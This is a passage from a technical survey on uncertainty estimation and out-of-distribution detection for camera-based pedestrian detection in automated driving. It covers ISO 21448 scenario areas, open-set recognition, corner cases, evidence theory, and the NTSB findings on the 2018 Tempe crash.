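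In practice, the sets also do not always nest. Developers who add a public dataset from another country may train the network on Chinese signs that their ODD excludes, so an input can be outside the ODD but familiar to the network. An ODD monitor should raise an alarm for such an input, but a novelty monitor should not. The pedestrian in reflective strips is the opposite case, inside the ODD but possibly absent from the training data. For a fully autonomous car meant to drive anywhere, C equals W, so the question about the ODD disappears, but the other two remain.

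### Open-set recognition

Ordinary classifiers are built on the closed-set assumption that every class they will meet was in the training data. In 2013, *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, gave the first formal account of open-set recognition, in which new classes may appear later and the classifier must be able to reject them. They illustrate the problem with a classifier trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the rest and labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, even a raccoon that lies far from any dog in the training data.

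Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data open space, and they measure how much of it a classifier claims. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where the classifier reports the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, let *O* be the open space, and let *S* be a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. The open space risk is

*R*(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*,

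the share of the claimed region that is open space. An invented case with a single feature, running from 0 to 100, shows how it works. Training pedestrians have values between 4 and 6, everything below 3 or above 7 counts as open space, and the classifier reports a pedestrian for any value above 3. It claims a stretch of length 97, of which 93 is open, so the risk is 0.96. A second boundary at 8 reduces the claimed stretch to 5 and the risk to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues' own method adds a second boundary in much this way. A boundary set too tightly would reject real pedestrians, so they minimise the sum of the open space risk and a weighted measure of the errors on the training data.

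The calculated risk depends heavily on choices that the data don't settle. If open space began at 8 instead of 7, the two-boundary classifier's risk would be zero. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is only one possibility. Whatever the formula, the farther an input lies from the training data, the less freely a classifier should assign it to a known class. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) points out that this differs from rejecting inputs on which the classifier is unsure, since a closed-set classifier can be very sure about an unfamiliar object such as a raccoon.

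A second quantity, openness, describes the problem rather than the classifier:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

Openness is 0 when the numbers of training classes, testing classes and target classes (the ones to recognise) are equal, and it approaches 1 as the number of testing classes grows. Geng and colleagues found a flaw in the formula, which gives −0.05 for 10 training classes, 15 testing classes and 3 target classes. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11. Neither version helps much in estimating danger on a road, where the number of classes has no limit and a familiar class with an unfamiliar appearance adds nothing to the count.

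By 2024, there was little difference between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) attributes the main difference to how researchers set up their benchmarks.

### Two meanings of "known"

Geng and colleagues trace the usual division of classes to *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014). Known classes have labelled examples in training. Known unknown classes supply negative examples, such as trees and bollards that a pedestrian detector learns to reject, and need not form meaningful groups. Unknown unknown classes are absent from training. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) adds that nobody can train a system to reject unknown unknown classes, because training on examples of them would make them known unknown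 classes.

In ISO 21448, a scenario is "known" if developers have identified it, whereas in open-set recognition a class is "known" if the training set contains it. If the makers of a car for Australia list a kangaroo crossing at dusk as a hazard and find in a track test that the car does not brake, the scenario is known and hazardous. But "kangaroo" is still an unknown unknown class for the network if the training images contain no kangaroos. The pedestrian in reflective strips may be the reverse, a known class in a scenario that no developer had thought of.

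The fourth combination, "unknown known", has two incompatible meanings. Geng and colleagues use it for classes that have no training examples but do have a description, such as a list of attributes. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, use it for novel views of known objects, caused by snow, rain or deformation. The reflective strips would fit this second meaning. Dhamija and colleagues do not focus on such cases, and open-set research has concentrated on new classes. That emphasis is questionable for road safety, because failing to detect people in unusual clothing is at least as worrying as failing to identify a kangaroo.

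### What object detectors learn to ignore

Object detection is inherently an open-set problem. A handwritten digit classifier may only ever receive inputs from ten classes, but a pedestrian detector has to distinguish pedestrians from everything else on the road, which no dataset can fully cover.

Image labelling adds a further complication, because annotators draw boxes only around objects in the classes on their list. If the list is "car" and "pedestrian", a pushchair, a dog or a fallen branch in the same photograph gets no box. Training treats every region without a box as background, so the network learns to report nothing where the pushchair is. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) notes that unknown objects are already present in the training images and that detectors easily confuse them with background.

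Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, adapt the division of classes to object detection. Known unknown classes appear in training images without a label or as background, and the detector learns to ignore them. It has not learned to ignore unknown unknown classes, so it may mistake them for classes it was trained to detect. In one of their pictures, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector trained on data without sheep, reports sheep as cows and horses with confidences of 90% to 98%.

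Miller and colleagues use the term "open-set error" only for such false detections. On a road, the objects that a detector has learned to ignore may be the greater danger. The network has processed hundreds of pushchairs in training and learned to output nothing for them. The pushchair is therefore close to the training images by any distance measure, and a novelty monitor would have nothing novel to flag. The effect varies between detectors, however. YOLO detectors, including SMIRK's, compute a score for whether a region contains any known object, and Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many unknown objects.

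Measuring open-set errors requires labelled unknown objects. Miller and colleagues produce them by choosing some classes of a labelled dataset and deleting every training image that contains one. From COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they kept 50 classes as known and used 30 as unknown. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue that if the unknown objects may be of any kind, researchers cannot properly evaluate how well a detector finds them. A street scene, for example, could contain one unknown building or forty unknown windows, depending on what counts as an object. They propose limiting the unknown classes to a stated super-class. For a braking function, the natural limit would be anything the car must not hit, but that defines the unknown by danger rather than by class.

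### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

Engineers call rare and difficult driving situations corner cases and have mostly defined them by listing examples, such as an unfamiliar animal, fog or an overexposed image. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), who did part of their research at BMW, object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that such lists ignore what data a given network was trained on. For example, one earlier paper lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive themselves under limited conditions, operate only in traffic jams.

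Under one definition, a new image *x* with label *y* is a corner case if and only if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where *P* is the distribution of the training data. A corner case can be semantic, covariate or both. In a semantic corner case, the label has almost no probability but the scene as a whole looks familiar. In a covariate corner case, the label is familiar but the whole image is improbable, as in heavy fog.

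Under this definition, an input stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training set. This is right because the term describes a relation between an input and a network. The definition also excludes dangerous situations that the training data covers well. For example, a child who may run out from behind parked cars is a reason to slow down, but not a corner case of perception.

The weak point is the probability of an image. A finite collection gives probability zero to every image not in it, including the next frame of a familiar street, so any useful estimate depends on how one measures similarity. In their most successful tests, Schmidt and colleagues estimated density in the internal features of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather. An image is then "unlike the training data" if the features this network computes for it are unlike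 those of the training images, so the result depends on what the network learned as well as what the data contain.

Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog at three densities and measured how often a foggy image got a more unfamiliar score than a clear one, where 50% would be chance. From the lightest fog to the densest, the results were 68%, 87% and 98.5%. The overlap between predicted and true image regions, for the better of two networks, was 75.8%, 73.6% and 68.5%. They conclude that light fog is hard to detect because it barely differs from the training data, and that it does little harm. That may well be true, but this reasoning makes the definition of a corner case hard to refute, since any failure to detect one could count as evidence that there was none.

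### A rare sign, an odd place and a new combination

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 traffic signs, three of them of one rare type. If the type is equally rare on the road, there is no distribution shift, and if the three pictures are labelled, the type is a known class. Hodge and colleagues would still place it outside M if the network had too little data to learn it, and Schmidt and colleagues would have to decide whether 0.00003 is approximately zero. "Out of distribution" can mean either that an input comes from another distribution or that it is improbable under the training distribution. A monitor receives a single image with no record of which distribution it came from, so it has to rely on improbability or some substitute. It will tend to treat the rare sign and a foreign one alike, which is probably what a safety engineer would want.

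Traffic lights and lorries are both familiar, but traffic lights lying on the back of a lorry are an unfamiliar combination. Schmidt and colleagues argue that this is like an unknown object for a network that relies on location, and not a corner case for a network that does not. That is sensible, but their formula includes only the data, and whether the scene is a corner case depends on the network. The network that ignores location may also cause the worse behaviour, because it correctly detects a red light and the car brakes for a signal that is being carried along the motorway.

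Familiar conditions can occur in a new combination. Suppose that 20% of the training images show night and 10% show fog, but none shows a foggy night. If night and fog were independent, we would expect 2% of the images to show both. Checking each condition separately finds nothing missing, and an ODD that allows night and fog also allows them together unless someone excludes the combination. Such gaps in the training data are unavoidable, because ten conditions with five settings each give almost ten million combinations. If a monitor treated every missing combination as out of distribution, it would raise alarms almost constantly.

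Networks differ in how well they cope with the combination. Schmidt and colleagues tested a harder case by adding fog to pictures of unfamiliar obstacles on the road. They set each network's threshold to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels and measured the share of ordinary pixels it flagged by mistake. The lightest fog raised that share from 26% to 45% for one network, while it stayed at about 16% for the other.

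### Networks pretrained on web-scale data

All these definitions rely on a single training set with known contents, but many newer networks have two training sets. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, first train them on unlabelled data, using targets that the algorithm derives from the data, and then fine-tune them on a smaller labelled set. If the first stage used billions of pictures from the web, these almost certainly include kangaroos, foggy nights and people in reflective clothing, even if the road scenes in the second stage don't.

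Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, any additional data remove the corresponding corner cases, and this explicitly includes leaks of supposedly unfamiliar data. Read strictly, the definition would mean that a kangaroo is no longer a corner case for such a network, although the fine-tuned detector still has no class for it and may still report nothing. But the definition also requires labels, which most web pictures lack, so it does not clearly settle whether the kangaroo is a corner case.

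Measuring unfamiliarity against the road scenes is practical and keeps the term well defined. Developers could use the web collection instead, but they often cannot inspect it, and the presence of foggy nights somewhere in it is little evidence that this detector will find a pedestrian in one. Using the road scenes does, however, weaken the second premise of the argument for monitors. For a network trained only on those scenes, distance from them is at least a plausible sign of epistemic uncertainty, but a pretrained network may represent a kangaroo well even if none appeared in its road scenes.

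Pretraining complicates semantic shift least, because a detector's list of output classes is short and documented regardless of the network's earlier training data, but it still blurs the line between known and unknown. Hodge and colleagues describe FodFoM, which combines several foundation models to generate images that resemble the known classes but differ from them. These images then serve as negative examples for training a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The models that generate them must already contain a lot of information about objects missing from the road dataset.

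## How the scenario areas correspond to kinds of uncertainty

ISO 21448 defines "unknown" without mentioning training data. The first premise of the argument for monitors is that unknown hazardous scenarios produce unfamiliar inputs. This premise therefore needs a link between what the developers have failed to identify and what the network has failed to learn. Several authors have proposed such a link, and their proposals differ partly because they consider different kinds of ignorance.

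### Whose ignorance

"Unknown" in the standard refers to what the developers know, whereas epistemic uncertainty in machine learning is a property of a trained model, and the two can change independently. An engineer who reads an accident report about reflective clothing and confirms the problem on a test track moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. This doesn't change the network's weights, so its epistemic uncertainty about such clothing stays the same. A company that trains its network on a million purchased street images may reduce the network's uncertainty about situations that nobody in the company has examined.

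Gansch and Adee treat aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty as properties of the developers' models. They describe development as a control loop in which an organisation steers a vehicle and its surroundings, learning about them through analysis and field observation and acting on them through the product it releases. A theorem from cybernetics holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Here, the models are the engineers' own ideas and the documents, diagrams and safety analyses in which they record them. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is much closer to the standard's "unknown", but no component in the car can compute it. Gansch and Adee also include networks that output epistemic uncertainty among their remedies, but there the term refers to the network's uncertainty.

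### Mappings based on the training data

The most direct mapping comes from Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. They give inputs from outside the training distribution as the example of unknown hazardous situations, and inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD) as the example of known hazardous ones. They don't argue for either pairing, but both have intuitive appeal. Developers write the ODD, so if they exclude heavy snow because their cameras fail in it, snow is a known hazard. Developers also don't collect training images of situations they haven't thought of, so those situations fall outside the training distribution.

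Both pairings have obvious exceptions. An ODD that lists the permitted roads and speeds also excludes countless situations that its authors never considered, and these are not known in any useful sense. Developers also find hazardous scenarios inside the ODD, where the function is supposed to work. The second pairing has a counterexample in the same paper. Mohseni and colleagues describe a separate class of error detectors for inputs that do come from the training distribution, on which networks often fail because they have learned poor internal representations. If the developers have not noticed such a failure and it makes the car behave hazardously, the scenario is in area 3, yet the input is not out of distribution. (The paper also explains aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty about unknown samples, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning.)

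*A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two pairings and connects them to kinds of uncertainty. It attributes aleatoric uncertainty to the sensors, and epistemic uncertainty to a training set that is too small or represents the ODD poorly. Gaps between the training scenarios and those on the road appear as dataset shift and out-of-distribution inputs. Developers can close these gaps by adding data or adjusting the ODD.

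The second remedy shows that the scenario areas and the kinds of uncertainty are only loosely connected. Removing night driving from the ODD reduces the risk, provided the car respects the limit, but it doesn't change the network, so a night image receives the same novelty score as before.

Arnez and colleagues also use "unknown unknowns" for out-of-distribution inputs on which a network is confident and wrong. If these inputs make up much of area 3, the first premise holds for them, because they are unlike the training data. But the second premise is doubtful, because the network's own uncertainty is low on these dangerous inputs. A monitor would need a novelty score that does not depend on the network's confidence.

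### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Gansch and Adee use the same phrase differently, calling epistemic uncertainty the "known unknown", because the modellers know what they lack, and ontological uncertainty the "unknown unknown". Epistemic uncertainty in this sense resembles area 2 and ontological uncertainty resembles area 3, but neither match is exact.

Developers may have no uncertainty about a known hazardous scenario. If they have driven at the dummy in reflective strips a hundred times and the car has never braked, they know both the condition and the outcome but don't have a fix.

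Nor are all unknown scenarios unknown unknowns. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written with Bosch, divides the unknown areas of the standard into three categories:

- The developers have defined a potential triggering condition but do not know how the system responds to it. Reflective clothing might be on their list, for example, but not yet tested.
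- The developers do not know the triggering condition at all. Electric scooters were in this position for anyone who designed a perception system before such scooters appeared in traffic.
- The developers know several conditions separately but not what they do in combination, such as dense traffic together with partly hidden objects.

Under Gansch and Adee's definitions, untested reflective clothing is a known unknown and the developers' uncertainty about it is epistemic, but it can still belong to area 3. Only a triggering condition that is missing altogether clearly matches ontological uncertainty. An unforeseen combination of conditions could count as either epistemic or ontological.

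Adee's thesis, in a case study of a lidar system for detecting vehicles, found an ordinary condition that experts had missed. The study started from an expert-drawn diagram of the presumed causes of missed detections, including occlusion, reflections and weather. Adee then used statistical tests to find recorded scenes that the diagram explained badly, and on this basis added traffic density as a new triggering condition. Dense traffic is common, so the data used to train a lidar detector on ordinary roads probably include a lot of it, even though the experts' diagram left it out. One case cannot show how often this happens.

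### Doubts about monitors for the unforeseen

Gansch and Adee doubt that monitoring suits ontological uncertainty. They divide the available measures into four groups. Prevention means simplifying the architecture or narrowing the ODD, and removal means improving analysis during development or observing vehicles in the field. Tolerance covers redundant sensors and networks that output their uncertainty. Forecasting means estimating how much uncertainty remains, which developers need to know when deciding on a release. In their view, tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build only limited knowledge into a system, and removal during use is better suited. But they add that prevention and removal will never be enough in open traffic, so the vehicle also needs some tolerance of unforeseen scenarios.

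These two positions are compatible if some forms of tolerance require less foresight than others. A lidar sensor returns an echo from a solid object whatever the object is. Similarly, a novelty monitor needs no description of a kangaroo, only a measure of how far an image is from familiar ones. However, that measure usually relies on features the network learned for telling cars from pedestrians, and if those features describe an object poorly, its image can be measured as close to familiar ones. The doubt does not prove that monitors must fail, but it is a reason to test them on unforeseen objects.

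Adee also argues that an algorithm cannot, by definition, quantify ontological uncertainty, because quantifying an uncertainty makes it epistemic. This is correct as a matter of terminology, but a monitor that gives a kangaroo a high score may still raise a useful alarm, even though it has not measured the developers' ignorance of kangaroos.

### Evidential networks

Adee's own approach is to record the developers' ignorance explicitly in the safety analysis. An ordinary Bayesian network assigns probabilities to named outcomes, such as "detected" and "not detected". Evidence theory, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, also permits a number on a set of outcomes, meaning that one of them will occur but the evidence does not favour either. These numbers, called belief masses, add up to 1. Write *m*(*A*) for the mass on a set *A*. The belief and the plausibility of an outcome *B* are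 then

bel(*B*) = Σ *m*(*A*) over all sets *A* contained in *B*,

pl(*B*) = Σ *m*(*A*) over all sets *A* that overlap with *B*.

Belief counts only the evidence that fully supports an outcome, while plausibility counts all the evidence compatible with it. The gap between them represents lack of knowledge. Adee's extended evidential networks can split this gap into parts because they add an outcome called "unknown" for whatever the analysts have failed to consider.

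The thesis's example is a lidar function that detects cars. Reflections and occlusion affect the lidar's performance, which affects detection. The masses supplied by experts give the following result.

| Set of outcomes | Mass | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 0.400 | Belief in detection |
| Not detected | 0.116 | Belief in a miss |
| Unknown | 0.116 | Ontological uncertainty |
| Detected or not detected | 0.168 | Epistemic uncertainty |
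| Any of the three | 0.200 | Epistemic and ontological uncertainty mixed |

The belief in detection is 0.4. Adding the epistemic mass gives 0.568, and adding the mixed mass as well gives the plausibility, 0.768. The experts can therefore say only that the system detects the car in between 40% and 77% of cases. The epistemic part of the gap is 0.1 when the lidar performs well and 0.2 when it performs badly, which suggests collecting more evidence about bad conditions.

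The ontological part is much weaker. Adee acknowledges that its value is purely an expert's guess, since recorded data have no label for things nobody thought of. The purely ontological mass also adds nothing to the plausibility of detection, whatever its size, because the set "unknown" does not overlap with "detected". The method can help developers decide whether to refine the existing model or rebuild it, but it describes the analysts' state of knowledge and gives no information about which images on the road will be dangerous.

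Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, apply evidence theory to a single hazardous scenario that they specify in advance. A car with a lidar sensor drives at 60 km/h on a country road in rain and patches of fog, and plans to overtake a cyclist while a lorry approaches. They identify eleven sources of uncertainty. Eight are aleatoric, including rain intensity, fog density and the scattering of the laser light. The quality of the network's training and the accuracy of its detections are epistemic, and the sensor's performance is both. Even a scenario that developers know in detail can therefore involve both kinds of uncertainty, so a scenario area can't be matched to just one kind.

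Patel and Jung's classification of fog also needs a qualification. More training cannot recover the information that fog removes from the sensor signal. But if the training set contains too little fog, which they list as a separate insufficiency in the same scenario, the resulting uncertainty is epistemic. Both problems can affect the same measurement.

### Uncertainty in the safety argument

The argument that a system is safe can also be uncertain. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call this assurance uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty in the environment, the observations and the technical system. They relate the standard's vocabulary to data in roughly the same way as Mohseni and colleagues. Known triggering conditions are inputs known to reveal an insufficiency in the trained model, and unknown ones are inputs that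 the training and test sets did not consider. Such inputs may be missed because the environment has shifted or because developers considered a feature irrelevant. The second reason covers more than inputs that are novel in the usual sense. For example, developers may have thousands of images of people in dark coats but never have checked whether coat colour affects detection.

Their definition of an acceptably safe system shows where the uncertainty enters. Let *i* be an input and *M*(*i*) the network's output for it. *A*(*i*) means that the input satisfies the developers' assumptions about the operating conditions, and *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) means that the output fulfils the safety requirements. If *P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting the input on the road, the system is acceptably safe when

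Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs with *A* and *G* / Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs with *A* ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion, here the smallest acceptable share of correct outputs. Nobody knows *P* exactly for road traffic. Developers instead count failures in a sample of test images, and treat the images as equally probable. Burton and Herd describe assurance uncertainty as ignorance of the difference between the failure rate estimated in this way and the actual one.

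That difference can be large even when every image is familiar. Suppose a test set has 9,500 daytime images with 2 failures and 500 night images with 8 failures. The estimated failure rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. If half of the images on the road are night images, the actual rate is about 0.8%, eight times the developers' estimate. Because this is a sub-population shift, a monitor that scores images one at a time would not reveal the problem.

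The requirement *G* can also be wrong. Burton and Herd trace many specification insufficiencies to a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The network's outputs may satisfy every written requirement while the vehicle does something nobody wanted. Burton and Herd conclude that ontological uncertainty cannot be managed from within the system and that resolving it requires an outside perspective with access to other knowledge. This agrees with Gansch and Adee's preference for field observation.

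### Nine cases for the pedestrian detector

The cases below apply these distinctions to the camera-based pedestrian detector with automatic braking. They are invented or simplified, and each placement assumes the facts in the first column. The last column gives the expected score from a monitor that measures distance from the training images.

| Case | Area | Kind of uncertainty | Relation to the training data | Novelty score |
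|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure a few pixels high, familiar from tests and too far away to require braking | 1 | Aleatoric | In distribution | Low |
| Dense fog, in which tests have shown that the detector misses people | 2 | Largely aleatoric | In distribution if training included such fog | High only if it did not |
| A kangaroo, for which the car failed to brake in a track test | 2 | Ontological for the network, not for the developers | New class | Probably high |
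| People in wheelchairs, whom the detector still misses after retraining | 2 | Disputed | In distribution | Low |
| A person in reflective strips, whom the detector misses and nobody considered | 3 | Epistemic | Familiar class with a new appearance | Perhaps high |
| A new type of vehicle that appears after release and that the detector ignores | 3 | Ontological for both the network and the developers | New class | Probably high |
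| People crouching beside parked cars, common in training but missed, which nobody has noticed | 3 | Epistemic by definition, but the estimate may be near zero | In distribution | Low |
| A person crossing where the planning software does not expect it, which nobody has noticed | 3 | Gap in the developers' specification | In distribution | Low |
| An oddly painted van that the detector correctly ignores, never tested | 4 | Epistemic | New appearance of an object outside the detector's task | High |

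The mapping from area 3 to out-of-distribution inputs works for the person in strips and the new type of vehicle. It fails for the people crouching beside cars and for the unexpected crossing. The kangaroo is out of distribution but in area 2, and the van is out of distribution but harmless. (Invented cases cannot say how common each kind is.)

In the wheelchair case, retraining can remove a monitor's alarm without correcting the detector's error. Images of wheelchairs may have been rare enough before retraining to get a high novelty score. The score falls once the developers have added many more, but the detector still misses many of the people in wheelchairs. More data has not helped but a better model might, and authors disagree about whether to call such uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. It is more useful for an engineer to ask whether a larger network or a second sensor solves the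 problem.

If a better network would detect the people crouching beside cars, the uncertainty about them is epistemic by definition. But if every member of an ensemble classifies low shapes beside cars as background, the ensemble's estimate of that uncertainty will be close to zero. How often detectors fail on familiar images like these has to be measured.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved both a perception problem and a gap in the specification. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the vehicle was driving on a designated test route at about 45 mph. Uber permitted tests at up to 45 mph on urban roads and at any time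 of day, the road was dry, and street lamps lit the scene. The vehicle was inside its ODD, so an ODD check would not have detected a problem.

The sensors did detect her. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the system classified her and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
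| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

These changing labels led to a wrong prediction because of two design rules. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also treated any object classified as "other" as static and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. According to the NTSB, the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The system could use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never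 classified her as one.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid the pedestrian without braking or steering harder than the system permitted. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

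A novelty score might not have been high for a person with a bicycle on a lit city street, although Uber's training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles across a road. Even a high score would only have indicated that the object did not fit the known classes, which the system had already concluded 5.2 seconds before impact, when it labelled the object "other". The car was then roughly 100 metres away and, at the system's own braking limits, needed a little over 40 metres to stop. The system had enough time to stop, but it was specified to treat an unrecognised object as stationary.

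The case also involved a limitation of perception, the unstable labels. A monitor that looked for rapid changes of class would have detected them from about four seconds before impact. Uber later ran revised software on the recorded sensor data. The revised software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It kept an object's past positions when the object's class changed, but it included other changes too, so the simulation does not show how much each contributed.

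Whether the scenario belonged to area 2 or area 3 depends on what Uber's engineers had worked out beforehand. They presumably knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but they may not have known how their two rules would handle a pedestrian whose label kept changing. If they didn't, this was an unidentified combination of familiar conditions, like Adee's example of traffic and occlusion. It arose in the software that used the network's output, so a monitor that examines only the network's input could not observe it.

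### How much of area 3 looks unfamiliar

The first premise is not always true, but it is plausible as a tendency. Developers compile scenarios and collect images from overlapping experience, so something missing from one is often missing from the other. A company that has tested only in California is likely to lack both snow scenarios and snow images. The link is weaker where data collection is automatic, because a fleet of cars records far more than anyone inspects. It is weaker still when the fault lies in the requirements or in later software.

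Novelty detection can help only in unknown hazardous encounters that involve unfamiliar inputs, so the share of such encounters limits how much risk it can remove. If 60 of every 100 unknown hazardous encounters involve unfamiliar inputs, and all 100 are equally severe, novelty detection can remove at most 60% of the risk from these encounters. That would require a monitor that recognised every unfamiliar input and a car that always responded in time. The true share is hard to estimate because counting unknown scenarios requires identifying them first, and search methods find some kinds more readily than others.

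The share is also likely to change as developers use the monitor. If they save every image that triggers an alarm, investigate it and retrain the network, they will steadily remove unfamiliar hazards from area 3. The people crouching beside parked cars will stay in area 3 because they trigger no alarm. The monitor will remain useful, since unfamiliar hazards will keep appearing as vehicles and fashions change. But the original hazards that remain will increasingly be ones it cannot detect.

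## Estimating a perception network's uncertainty while it runs

A single probability per box is not enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so a monitor needs either several predictions for the same image or an extra output that the network learned for this purpose. The second premise of the argument for monitors holds only if the uncertainty estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs, and the third holds only if the car's computer can produce the estimate for every frame.

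### Comparing several predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step, so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Normally all units stay on after training. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off random units while the car drives, and runs the network many times on each frame. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

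Developers train and store only one network, but the computing time grows with the number of passes. Arnez and colleagues consider this a major obstacle in safety-critical systems with tight time limits and little computing power. Developers usually apply dropout only to some of the deeper layers, though, so the earlier layers give the same result in every pass and need to run only once. The spread of the results also depends on the dropout rate. If the rate were almost zero, all passes would give almost the same result for every image, familiar or not.

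A deep ensemble is a set of several networks, often five, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Each network processes every frame. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of networks, and so does computing time unless they run in parallel. According to *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022), dropout needs more passes than an ensemble needs networks. In Arnez and colleagues' survey, ensembles needed the most computing resources but had the best calibration, meaning that their predicted probabilities were closest to actual success rates.

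Ensemble members can share their early layers to reduce computation, but this probably makes them more alike. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports that members disagreed less the longer they had trained as a single model before branching off.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights each, trained on only 20 examples, which left many combinations of weights undetermined. On inputs that depended on those combinations, the models disagreed, as the second premise requires. But the disagreement came from their random starting weights, so doubling the scale of these weights quadrupled the variance between the models' predictions. This variance equalled the true epistemic uncertainty only where the developers happened to choose the right scale. A disagreement of, say,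 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning for a monitor, and developers have to find a useful threshold by testing.

### Estimating uncertainty in one pass

Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty without repeated computation. For example, a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian can also output a variance, and training favors large variances where errors are large. The network learns the variance from noise in its training images, so the variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Sicking and colleagues note that most methods of this kind target aleatoric uncertainty. Another single-pass approach treats certain layers as sources of noise and calculates how the noise spreads through later layers.

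Evidential networks are the best-known attempt to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass. They are unrelated to Adee's evidential networks for safety analysis, apart from a shared origin in evidence theory. In a common design for classification, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*_k ≥ 0 for each of *K* classes. If α_k = *e*_k + 1 and *S* is the sum of all α_k, the probability of class *k* is α_k/*S* and the uncertainty is *K*/*S*.

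If the two classes are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" and there is no evidence for either, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 0.02, which would describe an ambiguous image of a familiar kind.

No training image is labeled with how much evidence the network should report. If training uses the log loss of the predicted probability, −log(α_y/*S*) for the correct class *y*, both cases above have the same loss, so training favors neither. Some methods instead average the log loss over all the class probabilities that the evidence allows. The loss is then 1.00 with no evidence and 0.70 with 49 units for each class, and it keeps falling as evidence grows, so training pushes the network to report as much evidence as possible. Developers counter this with a penalty on evidence, but the weight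 of the penalty then partly determines the uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made the general form of this objection in 2022.

Prior networks, a related method, supply the missing target by also training on examples that developers have marked as unfamiliar, for which the correct output is high uncertainty. This works to the extent that the examples, which developers have to choose in advance, resemble what the car later meets. Even without such a target, the evidence may still be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. That difference would be enough for an alarm, even if the evidence value does not measure ignorance.

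| Method | What developers train | What the car computes per frame | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | Many passes, each with random units off | Grows with the number of passes | One network |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks | One pass through each | Grows with the number of networks, unless they run in parallel | Grows with the number of networks |
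| Evidential network | One network with evidence outputs and a special loss | One pass | About one pass | One network |
| Noise propagation | One network, with some layers adapted | One pass that carries variances along | Somewhat more than one pass | About one network |

### Matching boxes from several networks

The outputs of an ensemble of classifiers are easy to compare because every member scores the same classes for the same input. Detectors each return a list of boxes, and these lists can differ in length and order, which makes them harder to compare. Detection also involves two kinds of uncertainty, which *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) calls semantic uncertainty (the object's class) and spatial uncertainty (the position and size of its box).

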